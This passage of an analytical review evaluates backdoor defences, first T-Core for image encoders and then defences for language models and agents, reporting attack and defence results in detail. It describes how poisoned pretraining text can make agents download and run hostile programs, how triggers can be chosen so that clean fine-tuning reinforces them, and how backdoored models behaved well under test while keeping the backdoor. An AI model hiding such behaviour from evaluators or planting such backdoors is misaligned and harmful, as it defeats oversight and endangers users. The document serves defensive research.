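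Accuracy on ordinary images (middle column) fell in 15 of the 17 combinations of encoder and task, by up to 24 points. It should have hardly changed if the discarded tenth consisted mainly of backdoor features. The filter discards a fixed share of every layer, so it probably removes many useful channels along with any harmful ones. The low ASR might even come from disrupting the encoder in general. Zhang and colleagues do not compare their filter with one that discards a tenth of the channels at random.

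### Growing the training pool

T-Core next trains the head and the new channels on the clean subset, and adds images to the pool in three phases.

In the first phase, it repeats ten rounds of training for a few epochs and then adding to the pool the 2% of outside images in each class that have the lowest loss. A network trained on clean images should have a low loss on a clean truck and a high loss on an aeroplane labelled "bird", so a low loss suggests that the label is right. Choosing within each class keeps the pool balanced. Otherwise the easiest classes would fill it, and the network would learn little about the rest.

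This rule becomes risky as the pool grows, because it has to take some images from the target class even when few clean ones are left there. The second phase therefore chooses the lowest-loss images from the whole dataset, again ten times. If the remaining "bird" images all have high losses, T-Core can take images of trucks and cats instead.

Eventually the images outside the pool are mostly poisoned ones and difficult clean ones, and both have a high loss. To separate them, the third phase makes a copy of the network and trains it for one epoch on the outside images. For each image it calculates

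drop(x) = loss before the trial epoch − loss after it

and adds the 5% with the smallest drop. Suppose the loss on a blurred but genuine bird falls from 2.0 to 1.6, while the loss on an aeroplane with a trigger falls from 3.0 to 0.5. The drops are 0.4 and 2.5, so T-Core adds the bird. The idea is that a network picks up a trigger quickly but needs more time for an unusual bird. It comes from Adaptively Splitting Dataset, a defence that *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* lists among the successors of Anti-Backdoor Learning.

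Zhang and colleagues had rejected nearly the same idea when they tested Anti-Backdoor Learning, because a new head on a clean encoder did not learn poisoned images faster than clean ones. The idea is more plausible here because the network already recognises most clean images, so their loss has less room to fall. Poisoned images are also more concentrated outside the pool. In the CIFAR-10 test with Blended, they made up 2.5% of the full dataset but about a quarter of the 5,000 images left at the end.

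This third rule selects a large share of the final pool. Zhang and colleagues give 2% as the rate for each of the first two phases, though their main CIFAR-10 results match a run that used 5% in the second. If the rates apply to the images still outside the pool, the first two phases enlarge the pool from 10% of the data to about 40% with a second-phase rate of 2%, or about 56% with a rate of 5%. The third rule then selects images until the pool reaches the stopping point of 90%.

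### Results in the four poisoning cases

The next table shows results for the complete defence, including seed selection and expansion. The BadEncoder encoders were pre-trained on CIFAR-10. Where two attackers acted independently, the first ASR is for the encoder's trigger and the second is for the dataset's.

| Poisoned source | Attack | Task | Accuracy without / with T-Core | ASR without / with T-Core |
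|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | BadEncoder | GTSRB | 80.77% / 90.86% | 99.63% / 3.90% |
| Encoder | BadEncoder | STL-10 | 76.58% / 55.23% | 98.51% / 4.29% |
| Encoder | CorruptEncoder | ImageNet-10 | 82.35% / 72.82% | 58.46% / 1.03% |
| Dataset | Blended | CIFAR-10 | 84.84% / 87.35% | 89.12% / 5.90% |
| Dataset | BadNets | ImageNet-10 | 85.06% / 80.46% | 92.85% / 3.86% |
| Both, same trigger | BadEncoder | GTSRB | 78.45% / 91.92% | over 99% / below 0.1% |
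| Both, same trigger | BadEncoder | STL-10 | 76.79% / 66.24% | 100% / about 1.4% |
| Both, two attackers | CorruptEncoder and BadNets | ImageNet-10 | 84.41% / 82.35% | 34.91% and 82.73% / 1.33% and 4.55% |

Zhang and colleagues report that the ASR was below 10% in every test with a single attacker. With two attackers, it exceeded 10% in at least one case, where BadNets combined with a DRUPE encoder still had an ASR of 10.92% on STL-10.

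Ordinary mistakes could account for the remaining ASR on some tasks. If the STL-10 classifier in the second row spread its mistakes evenly over the wrong classes, its ASR would be about 5% even without a backdoor, so the measured 4.29% is not evidence that one remains. On GTSRB, evenly spread mistakes would give an ASR of only 0.2%, so the measured 3.90% may include some remaining effect of the trigger, although uneven mistakes could also raise it.

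### Where the gain in accuracy comes from

T-Core makes the classifier ten points more accurate on traffic signs, which seems a suspiciously large gain for a defence. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the retrained channels, but T-Core can adapt part of the encoder to traffic signs, while the undefended classifier they compare it with has a completely frozen encoder. With BadEncoder on GTSRB, training only the head after filtering gave 63.70% accuracy, well below the undefended classifier's 80.77%.

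The same is true of dataset poisoning. On GTSRB with BadNets, bootstrapping from a clean tenth of the data gave 78.65% accuracy when it trained only the head, compared with 81.79% for the undefended classifier. The complete defence, which also retrains a tenth of the channels, reached 92.03%. A fair baseline would retrain as many channels in the undefended classifier, which would probably raise its accuracy too.

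Zhang and colleagues also say that T-Core improves accuracy in most cases. When only the encoder was poisoned, T-Core raised accuracy in 9 of 17 combinations, all of them on GTSRB (road signs) or SVHN (house numbers). Accuracy fell every time on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and ImageNet-10, which contain photographs of ordinary objects. The split was identical when the data carried the same trigger as the encoder.

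The accuracy loss is worst on STL-10. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its small training set, since T-Core stops after 4,500 of the 5,000 images. The images it leaves out are also the hardest, so losing them probably lowers accuracy more than losing a random tenth would. The filtered encoder reached 76.26% when the user retrained on all the clean data, compared with 55.23% for the complete defence, so the filter seems to do little harm here and most of the loss must come from how T-Core selects and adds images. But scarce data cannot explain every drop, because accuracy also fell from 75.31% to 56.66% with a CTRL encoder on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images.

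For 14 of the 17 combinations, T-Core was less accurate when the fine-tuning data were clean than when they contained the encoder's trigger. With CorruptEncoder, accuracy was 72.82% with clean data and about 81.5% with poisoned data. Poisoned fine-tuning data should not make a classifier better at ordinary images, so the settings may have differed between the two sets of tests, or results may vary a lot from run to run. Zhang and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so small differences between their figures deserve little weight.

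### When to stop adding images

The user has to stop adding data to the pool before it contains too many poisoned samples. Zhang and colleagues varied the stopping point on CIFAR-10, where the full dataset contained 1,250 images poisoned with the Blended attack.

| Share of the data in the pool | Accuracy | ASR | Poisoned images in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 77.10% | 1.56% | 0 |
| 80% | 80.63% | 2.31% | 0 |
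| 85% | 82.26% | 3.71% | 5 |
| 90% | 87.35% | 5.90% | 13 |
| 95% | 86.62% | 79.38% | 88 |
| 97% | 85.54% | 71.54% | 568 |

Increasing the pool from 90% to 95% of the dataset brings back most of the backdoor, even though only 88 of its 47,500 images are poisoned, or fewer than one in 500. Stopping early is safe but lowers accuracy, by almost seven percentage points with a pool of 80%. A large pool was less risky with SIG. At 95% it contained 9 poisoned images and the ASR was 3.11%, and even at 97% the ASR was only 12.48%.

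Zhang and colleagues advise tuning the stopping point to the kind of poisoning, but T-Core is meant for users who don't know the kind. They would get little warning from accuracy, which falls by less than a point when the stopping point moves from 90% to 95%. A user who chooses 90% is relying on a rule that works for these attacks at these poisoning rates.

That rule cannot work if the data contain too much poison, because at 90% T-Core leaves out only a tenth of the images. If attackers poisoned a fifth of every class, at least half of the poisoned images would enter the pool, however well T-Core ranked them. The published tests poison the data for only one target class at a time, so they do not reach this limit.

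The speed of selection also matters. Against the Blended attack, adding 1% per class in the first phase and 2% overall in the second gave an ASR of 4.48%. With rates of 5% and 10%, the ASR was 44.15% and accuracy was six points lower. Larger steps did more harm in the first phase than in the second. Rates of 5% and then 2% gave an ASR of 8.46%, while 2% and then 5% gave 5.90%.

### Dormant backdoors and later fine-tuning

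Zhang and colleagues measure the ASR at the end of T-Core's own training, which is a better test than measuring it right after pruning. The filtered encoders also kept a low ASR when the user trained a new head on clean data. But 90% of the channels still have the weights that the provider or attacker gave them, and they report no test in which a user later fine-tunes the whole network, so it is unknown whether the backdoor would rebound.

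They did not test dormant backdoors either. Jin and colleagues tried seven defences against Poison-then-Hide, but not T-Core. T-Core's filter might not help, because it keeps the channels that contribute most to the user's task, and Jin and colleagues suspect that their backdoor shares its features with that task. If they are right, the filter would rate the channels that carry the backdoor as trustworthy.

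In *Dormant Backdoor* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues report an attack that needs less knowledge of the user's task than Poison-then-Hide. The attacker simulates clean fine-tuning on a public dataset and prepares the model so that the backdoor works only after fine-tuning. They prepared CLIP models using ImageNet alone, then fine-tuned them with LoRA on five other datasets. The ASR was at most 0.61% before fine-tuning and at least 99.16% on every dataset afterwards. All seven defences they tried missed the attack, but again they did not test T-Core.

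The backdoor also became active when the user trained very little of the model. In tests on Caltech101, a collection of object photographs, the ASR was 95.93% when the user updated only the bias terms and 98.95% when the user updated only the normalisation layers. T-Core also updates a small part of the encoder on clean images, so its training could activate such a backdoor, though T-Core might also discard the channels the backdoor needs.

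As with Poison-then-Hide, the trigger may have some effect even without the poisoning. Li and colleagues do not report how often the same trigger fools a model fine-tuned from an untampered encoder. A test of T-Core on either attack should include that comparison and a second round of clean fine-tuning after the defence.

### Vision Transformers and computing costs

A Vision Transformer divides an image into patches and relates them to one another, mostly using large linear layers where a ResNet uses convolutional channels. To apply T-Core to this architecture, Zhang and colleagues treat each row of a linear layer's weight matrix as a channel and use the transformer's normalisation layers for the damaging step. The caption of their results swaps the labels for encoder and dataset poisoning, but readers can tell which is which from the names of the attacks.

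| Poisoned source | Attack | Accuracy without / with T-Core | ASR without / with T-Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | BadNets | 72.17% / 70.94% | 87.57% / 4.35% |
| Dataset | Blended | 72.09% / 70.91% | 82.53% / 3.55% |
| Dataset | SIG | 72.03% / 70.94% | 62.99% / 3.15% |
| Encoder | BadEncoder | 60.33% / 56.46% | 98.79% / 0.26% |
| Encoder | DRUPE | 66.22% / 64.95% | 99.83% / 4.50% |
| Both, same trigger | BadEncoder | 58.02% / 55.55% | 99.99% / 2.50% |
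| Both, same trigger | DRUPE | 66.20% / 65.25% | 99.99% / 5.57% |

The defence worked about as well as it did on the ResNet, and it lowered accuracy by one to four points. The gains on GTSRB and SVHN did not appear here. Zhang and colleagues did not test two independent attackers in this setting.

T-Core took 1,102 seconds on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18: 294 to select the seeds, 60 to expand them, 106 to filter the encoder and 642 for the final training. The detailed figures list peak memory of 5,312 MB during seed selection and 4,794 MB during the final training, although the paper's text gives a peak below 5 GB.

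Training fewer than a tenth of the encoder's parameters saves little memory on a network this small. The new channels are spread over many layers, so the device still has to store intermediate results throughout the network. The only saving is the memory for the fixed channels' gradients and Adam running averages, about 120 MB, or 2.5% of the peak during the final training. With a billion parameters, the saving would be around 11 GB, which could determine whether training is possible, but Zhang and colleagues did not test an encoder of that size.

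### Other ways to get a clean model

All of T-Core's results come from the team that designed it. The closest alternative, *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), is for language models that generate text. It covers poisoned training data and models that already have a backdoor, but as separate settings. In both, the defender must know the attacker's goal, such as getting the model to answer harmful requests, but doesn't need to know the trigger. T-Core doesn't require knowing the attacker's goal, but Zhang and colleagues leave language models and CLIP to future work.

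Many users have simpler options, the first of which is to replace the encoder. Some defences for suspect encoders, such as *DEFUSE*, already assume that the defender has access to alternatives, in its case public encoders such as DINOv2. A defender with this access could often build the classifier on DINOv2 directly. For an ordinary task, the change may not reduce accuracy. On GTSRB, a head on Zhang and colleagues' clean encoder had an accuracy of 81.79% despite the BadNets images in its training data, compared with 80.77% on BadEncoder's encoder. However, replacing the encoder does not remove poison from the fine-tuning data, and a specialised field such as pathology may have no good substitute.

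Training the whole network from scratch also removes any backdoor in the encoder, because it keeps none of the encoder's weights. Fine-tuning the whole suspect encoder is less safe, because a backdoor can survive it or even become active. Neither approach deals with poisoned data, though full training makes simple attacks easier to detect. On GTSRB, a small network trained from scratch would be a natural competitor to T-Core, which reaches 90.86% accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues do not report results for one. Training from scratch is much less attractive on a dataset as small as STL-10, but T-Core also loses the most accuracy there.

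A user who can buy or collect enough clean data for the whole task doesn't need the suspect dataset. With less clean data, the user can try to repair a trained model. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) widens the gap between the scores of the suspected target class and the other classes, then prunes the channels linked to the backdoor. It reports effective repairs of convolutional networks and Vision Transformers with clean data equal to 0.1% of the dataset. On CIFAR-10 that would be 50 images, or five per class.

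*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) presents a method that also needs only a small share of clean examples and works on CLIP and on encoders trained with SimCLR. Reordering a network's hidden units does not change its output, so many sets of weights are equivalent. The method uses curved paths between these sets to raise the loss on poisoned examples while limiting the damage to clean accuracy.

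Both methods would need to be tested with only the head trainable, since I-BAU and FT-SAM failed in that setting. Bootstrapping makes better use of the same data. On GTSRB with BadNets, when half the data were known to be clean and only the head was trainable, it reached 82.12% accuracy with an ASR of 0.04%.

Zhang and colleagues found that screening a model's inputs, instead of changing the model, was unreliable. SCALE-UP, which checks whether a prediction stays the same as pixel values increase, flagged 92.80% of BadNets images on CIFAR-10 but also 33.98% of ordinary ones. With BadEncoder, it flagged 33.60% of triggered images and 37.00% of ordinary ones, slightly worse than chance.

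These options can be combined with parts of T-Core. A user who can replace the encoder but not the data could apply seed selection, expansion and bootstrapping to the new encoder and skip the channel filter. This would avoid discarding useful channels from an encoder the user has good reason to trust.

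## Backdoors in language models that go through several training stages

The T-Core paper includes no tests on language models, where the training and the attacker's goals are different. A model that writes text has no separate classification head, so developers often continue training the whole model, in several stages. The attacker seldom wants a particular label, and may instead want the model to comply with harmful requests, reveal private text or run a command on the user's computer.

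### The stages after pre-training

Pre-training teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) in a huge body of text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which usually combines some of the following:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example responses.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other.
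- Reinforcement learning has the model attempt tasks and makes attempts that earn a higher reward more likely.

As in the fine-tuning of encoders, none of these stages directly penalises the attacker's behaviour if the trigger never appears in the data.

For language models, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered prompts that produce the attacker's behaviour. Unlike with image classifiers, the ASR of an untampered language model is often close to zero, because the model almost never prints one specific command by accident. Evaluation choices can still inflate the ASR, such as how many attempts the attacker gets per prompt.

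### Early evidence of persistence

The best-known early study is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained backdoors into language models and then applied standard safety training. According to the 2025 survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training designed to remove unsafe behaviour. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, and they then behaved well in tests while keeping the backdoor.

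Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pre-training, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, questioned whether a real attacker would have that access and simulated an attacker who can only add documents to the pre-training data. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then applied clean supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

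They report that three of their four attacks persisted. One of these was not a backdoor, because it changed the model's stated beliefs for every user, without a trigger. Of the three backdoors, two persisted. One made the model write gibberish in response to up to 100% of triggered prompts after post-training. The other made it repeat the text it had been given, which could expose a company's private instructions. The third backdoor, which was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not persist.

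This may be because the safety data contained good responses to the kind of request this backdoor exploits, so clean training counteracted it fairly directly, whereas nothing in the data trained the model not to write gibberish after the trigger. Zhang, Rando and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they leave open why their result differs from that of *Sleeper Agents*.

### The number or the share of poisoned documents

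If attackers always needed to poison the same share of the data, such as 0.1%, large models would be harder to poison because their datasets are larger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter at each model size, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

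The backdoor again made the model write gibberish. It worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the largest dataset would have to supply 260 million tokens, roughly 600 times as many.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they resumed the pre-training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%, but the ASR depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Packing many of these examples into one training step made each one less effective. They suspect the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

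They then repeated the test during fine-tuning, where the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the amount of clean data. But this experiment varied only the number of harmless instructions. For every poisoned example, the dataset included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The result therefore shows that ordinary instructions do not dilute the backdoor much, but the experiment did not test what would happen if the user added many more refusals.

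These counts are the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor, and making it last may take more. When Souly and colleagues continued pre-training on clean text, the ASR of the language switch slowly fell. They compared three ways of mixing the poison into the data. All three gave an ASR of almost 100% at first, but the backdoors then faded at different rates, so a high ASR straight after poisoning is a poor guide to how long a backdoor will last. One backdoor that at first faded faster than another later ended up stronger.

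### From poisoned web text to a finished agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a backdoor through every training stage in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models from scratch using the architecture of Qwen3, a family of open language models, at three sizes (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters). Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning to turn each model into an agent that acts by writing commands for a computer's terminal. The attacker wanted the agent to download and run a hostile program.

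They compared two kinds of trigger. A rare string does not occur in normal text, so the attacker has to place it somewhere the agent will read it. An ordinary string, such as a file path containing a company's name, may appear in the target's own files or requests. The file paths used in testing did not appear in the poisoned documents.

The table shows the results for their stronger attack, averaged over three training runs. The ASR is the percentage of about 1,000 prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts contained the attacker's command.

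| Trigger | Parameters | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | Range of final ASR across runs | Final rate for a single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6 billion | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary string | 1.7 billion | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary string | 4 billion | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |
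| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues justify counting 32 attempts by noting that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The last column better shows how often a single request goes wrong. In the largest model, this happened about half the time with the ordinary string and about one time in 55 with the rare one.

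The two measures together also show how the successes are distributed. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance on each attempt, the share with at least one success in 32 would be

1 − (1 − 0.018)³² ≈ 44%

The measured 10.5% is much lower, so the rare string must work repeatedly on a few prompts and hardly ever on the rest. An attacker who can choose the request around the string would succeed more often than the average.

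Almost all of this effect comes from the poisoning. Models trained without poison never produced the command, even on prompts with a trigger. The poisoned models were about as capable as the clean ones, so ordinary tests would not have exposed them.

The gap between the two triggers, 92.7% against 10.5%, may partly reflect the requests they appeared in. Hu and colleagues put the ordinary string, a path, in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a program is a plausible response. They put the rare string in unrelated tasks, after excluding requests to download or install anything. When they removed the rare string from its prompts, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. They report no such test for the setup requests, so the poisoned agent might also run the command on some of those requests without the path. Repeating them with a neutral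 path would show whether it does.

### How the backdoor changes during post-training

After pre-training, the ASR on the largest model was only 30.2% with the ordinary string and 0.4% with the rare one. Supervised fine-tuning on clean data raised these figures to 92.0% and 13.1%. Hu and colleagues attribute the low initial rates to the model not yet having learned the conversation format used in the test. The backdoor looks dormant after pre-training, although the attacker did nothing to hide it, and someone who tested only the pre-trained model could miss it.

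DPO changed the ASR very little, but the DPO training here was light. It used 9,369 pairs of responses about safety, or about 220 updates, with a peak learning rate one fortieth of that in supervised fine-tuning. Longer DPO on data closer to the agent's work might have a larger effect. Reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks lowered the ASR slightly in most cases.

How the poisoned documents presented the association mattered far more. The attack was stronger when they stated the rule in ordinary prose than when they gave sample conversations in which the agent followed it. With the ordinary string, the conversation-based attack had a final ASR of only 3.2% in the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns the rule as a fact from prose, which post-training does not correct, while later conversations overwrite a pattern learned from conversations. The prose documents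 are also harder to filter out because they look less like an attack.

On average, the backdoor survived better in larger models. All three sizes were trained on the same amount of clean and poisoned text, so the dataset cannot explain the difference. But the results varied widely between runs, and four billion parameters is small by current standards. Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but this is an extrapolation.

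They also tried much less poison, with one run for each setting. Five runs with 250 documents together covered both triggers and all three model sizes, and the ASR after post-training was zero in every one. Souly and colleagues had found 250 documents to be enough, but for a simpler behaviour and without post-training. With 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts in the largest model.

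These smaller tests do not support a simple rule about how ASR depends on model size or the number of documents. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the final ASR was 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. The larger models also had more clean text in these runs. However, 20.8% is about five times the middle model's average in the main experiment, which used a higher share of poison. Much of this is probably due to variation between runs.

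### When later training weakens a backdoor

The persistence of other attacks on language models ranges from almost complete to none. The table compares their ASR before and after clean training.

| Attack | Attacker's goal | Later clean training | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malice in Agentland | Leak a user's data | Reinforcement learning on customer-service tasks | 99.7% | 99.6% |
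| P-Trojan | Refuse to answer | Film reviews, then code and mathematics with some reviews | 100% | 100% |
| P-Trojan | Refuse to answer | Film reviews, then only code and mathematics | 100% | 67% |
| Unoptimised trigger | Refuse to answer | Film reviews | 46% | 0% |
| MetaBackdoor | Reveal hidden instructions | News classification | Up to 100% | About 40% |

The first row comes from *Malice in Agentland*, by Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025). Reinforcement learning raised the agent's success on ordinary tasks from 35.4% to 45.3% without weakening the backdoor. They point out that the reward depended only on completing the task, which an agent can do while also leaking data. Even a stricter reward would probably have missed the leak here, because the training tasks did not contain the trigger.

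Boisvert and colleagues also fine-tuned backdoored models on thousands of clean examples. The ASR stayed above 90% for agents that call software tools and at 100% for agents that browse the web. These backdoors were strong because a quarter or half of the data used to plant them was poisoned, so the results are weaker evidence that a backdoor planted with very little poison would persist.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han et al., 2026) introduces P-Trojan, an attack designed so that clean training reinforces the backdoor. Like RIPPLe, it uses the gradients of the clean task and the backdoor, but it chooses a trigger that makes the two gradients point in similar directions. In one comparison, the gradients' cosine similarity was 0.60 for P-Trojan and 0.20 for an unoptimised trigger of rare tokens. After clean fine-tuning, P-Trojan's ASR was still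 100%, while the other attack's had fallen to 70%.

Optimising the trigger without this alignment was not enough to preserve the backdoor. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a trigger optimised only to produce the attacker's output also had an ASR of 100% at first, but training on clean film reviews reduced it to 4%.

P-Trojan faded most when the user stopped training on film reviews, the task it was designed for. The model's accuracy on reviews also fell, to about 81%. Mixing some reviews back in restored both the accuracy and the backdoor, so a user who protects the model's old skills may also protect the backdoor. The ASRs are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 test prompts. With that many, the 67% would have a margin of error of about nine points. Cui and colleagues do not report how often their optimised trigger affects an untampered model.

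The backdoor in MetaBackdoor (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) activates when the input reaches a certain length, rather than in response to trigger text, so a long conversation can activate it without an attacker's help. After fine-tuning on news classification, the backdoor's success rate fell to about 40%, while accuracy on the new task was normal.

A length trigger may be easier to weaken because clean data can contain it by chance, and any long input followed by a normal response contradicts the backdoor. In a separate test, Wen and colleagues added such examples while planting the backdoor. With 100 of them, the attack success rate was 78.12% for a trigger that required one exact length and 94.90% for one that covered every length above a threshold. Wen and colleagues do not say how many of the news articles were long enough to contradict the backdoor, so the fall to 40% could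 come from these contradictions or from the change of task.

More clean training does not always make a backdoor less effective. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoor that lets a model's publisher extract the data on which a user later fine-tunes it. The extracted text matched the user's data more closely as fine-tuning went from one to ten passes. The paper suggests that fine-tuning may reinforce the backdoor, but the model also memorises its data better with each pass, and that alone could explain the increase.

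Gloaguen and colleagues' (2025) finetuning-activated backdoors resemble the dormant backdoors in image encoders, because the harmful behaviour appears only after the user fine-tunes the model. But here fine-tuning itself activates the behaviour, so the prompt need not contain a trigger.

A backdoor is therefore least likely to persist when clean examples contradict the behaviour the attacker planted, when the attacker did little to protect the backdoor, or when later training moves far from the task that supports it. A user who does not know the trigger can deliberately arrange only the last of these, and the model may then lose skills the user wants to keep.

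### Inspecting weights and searching for triggers

A user can instead look for the backdoor. Watch the Weights, a 2025 method, examines what fine-tuning changed. It subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's,

ΔW = W_tuned − W_base

and finds the few directions that account for most of the difference. It then measures how strongly ordinary inputs activate these directions and flags any later input outside the normal range.

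The method needs an earlier version of the model without the backdoor. Suppose an attacker adds a change B to clean weights W₀ and releases the result, and the user's fine-tuning adds U. If the user compares the fine-tuned model with the one they downloaded, the backdoor cancels out:

(W₀ + B + U) − (W₀ + B) = U

The user would need W₀ to see B, but no clean W₀ ever existed if the poison was in the pre-training data, as in the experiments by Hu and colleagues.

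Watch the Weights also needs examples of normal use. Boisvert and colleagues found that it flagged every malicious task, but also 97% of harmless tool-use tasks and all harmless browsing tasks, which is hardly better than flagging everything. They attribute the false alarms to the examples used to set the normal range, which differed from the test tasks. More representative examples might help.

Trigger reconstruction is harder for text than for images because the defender has to search through separate tokens instead of adjusting pixels gradually. Qwen3's vocabulary has 151,669 tokens, so there are about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers. BAIT avoids this search by looking for an output that the model produces with unusual ease. It needs no clean copy of the model, but it works only if the attacker's output is distinctive. When Wen and colleagues tried BAIT on MetaBackdoor, it found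 no meaningful target. This is understandable because the backdoor is triggered by input length, though a defender who suspected this could test similar inputs of different lengths.

Prompt screening did little better against MetaBackdoor. ONION, which deletes improbable words, left the ASR at 90.5% even in its most aggressive setting. The small reduction occurred because the deletions made some inputs too short. Cui and colleagues had more success against P-Trojan with BadActs, a detector that examines a model's internal activations. It caught 99% of triggered prompts but also flagged 10% of clean ones. If one prompt in 1,000 contained the trigger, a user would see about 100 false alarms for every triggered prompt it caught.

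### Repairing or merging the model

CROW, a 2024 method, trains the model to keep its internal states consistent from layer to layer. It assumes that a trigger makes them change more abruptly than ordinary text does. With hₗ(x) for the state after layer l, it adds the term

average over layers of [1 − sim(hₗ(x), hₗ₋₁(x))]

to the usual training loss, and slightly alters the input embeddings to make the term as large as possible. The user needs a small set of clean text but does not have to know the trigger.

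BEEAR, also from 2024, resembles I-BAU, the repair method for image classifiers. It searches for one change to the model's internal state that brings out the unwanted behaviour on many prompts, then trains the model to behave well despite that change. The user therefore needs trusted examples of good behaviour and some idea of what the attacker wants. BEEAR would be more useful, for example, against a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests than against one whose purpose the user cannot guess. Wen and colleagues tested neither method on their length trigger.

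Model merging blends the suspect model's weights with those of a clean one:

θ = (1 − α)·θ_suspect + α·θ_clean

Suppose the attacker's output normally scores 2 points below the correct one, and the trigger adds 6 points to it in the suspect model but none in the clean one. If mixing the weights mixed the scores in the same proportion, the trigger would add 3 points in an even mixture, and the attacker's output would still score higher. With three quarters of the clean model, the trigger would add only 1.5 points, which is too few to change the result. Real networks are not linear, so the user would have to find a suitable α by experiment, and without the trigger they cannot tell when the backdoor is gone.

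The other model must be clean and compatible. Two models fine-tuned from the same poisoned base could both contain the backdoor, and blending them would then not remove it.

### Filtering the tuning data

If the base model is trustworthy, the user can screen the fine-tuning data. Boisvert and colleagues tested four guardrail models, which look for harmful or suspicious text. None caught more than 8% of the poisoned examples that an attacker had inserted directly. One flagged 7.8% of the poisoned tool-use examples and 51.8% of the clean ones, apparently because the clean ones contained addresses and card numbers.

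An attacker may not need access to the dataset. Developers often train a smaller model on records of a stronger model carrying out tasks. Boisvert and colleagues placed hostile instructions in the web pages and tools that the stronger model used, so that it produced the poisoned examples itself. After training on them, the smaller model had an attack success rate of 100% for tool use and 91.65% for web browsing. Some of these attacks would have succeeded without a backdoor, since the same instructions worked 17% and 41% of the time, respectively, without the poisoned training.

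Filtering worked best against this attack, probably because the hostile instructions remained visible in the data. One guardrail caught 69.3% of the 1,242 poisoned browsing examples without flagging any clean ones. That would still leave about 380 poisoned examples, more than the 225 at which Boisvert and colleagues began to see an effect in their other browsing experiment, although that experiment used a different trigger.

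Limiting what an agent may do requires less knowledge of the attack. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents in isolation, allowing only approved commands, and asking a person to confirm risky ones. These measures leave the backdoor in the model but can prevent it from causing harm. A second model that judges each action may be less reliable. In the browsing test, the attack success rate was still 84.55% and 92.73% with two such guardrails.

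### When both the model and the data are suspect

The table summarises what each kind of defence takes for granted.

| Defence | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|
| Watch the Weights | An earlier version of the model, and examples of normal use |
| BAIT | No other model, but the attacker's output must be distinctive |
| CROW | A small set of clean text |
| BEEAR | Examples of good behaviour, and a guess at the attacker's goal |
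| Model merging | A compatible clean model |
| Filtering the tuning data | The base model and the filter |

Most published tests examine one source of poison at a time. Boisvert and colleagues tested poisoned data and backdoored base models separately. Cui and colleagues tested their detector only on a model backdoored before release, and Wen and colleagues tested theirs only on models with poisoned fine-tuning data. CROW and BEEAR use clean examples to repair a finished model, so in principle they could be applied after fine-tuning to backdoors from both sources. But the user would have to find those clean examples outside the suspect dataset.

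Combining defences may not solve this either. Li, Liu and colleagues found that a defence designed for one phase of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another. A user who filters the data and then repairs the model would need evidence that the combination works. A useful test would be to put the same trigger in both the base model and the tuning data, as Zhang and colleagues did for image classifiers, then apply the defence and measure the ASR again after further clean training.

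## What can be proved about backdoors and clean training

Experiments can only show how a defence performs against existing attacks, whereas a proof can cover every attack that fits its assumptions, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. However, those assumptions have to hold for a real encoder and a real dataset, and users often cannot check whether they do.

### When a trigger is an ordinary feature

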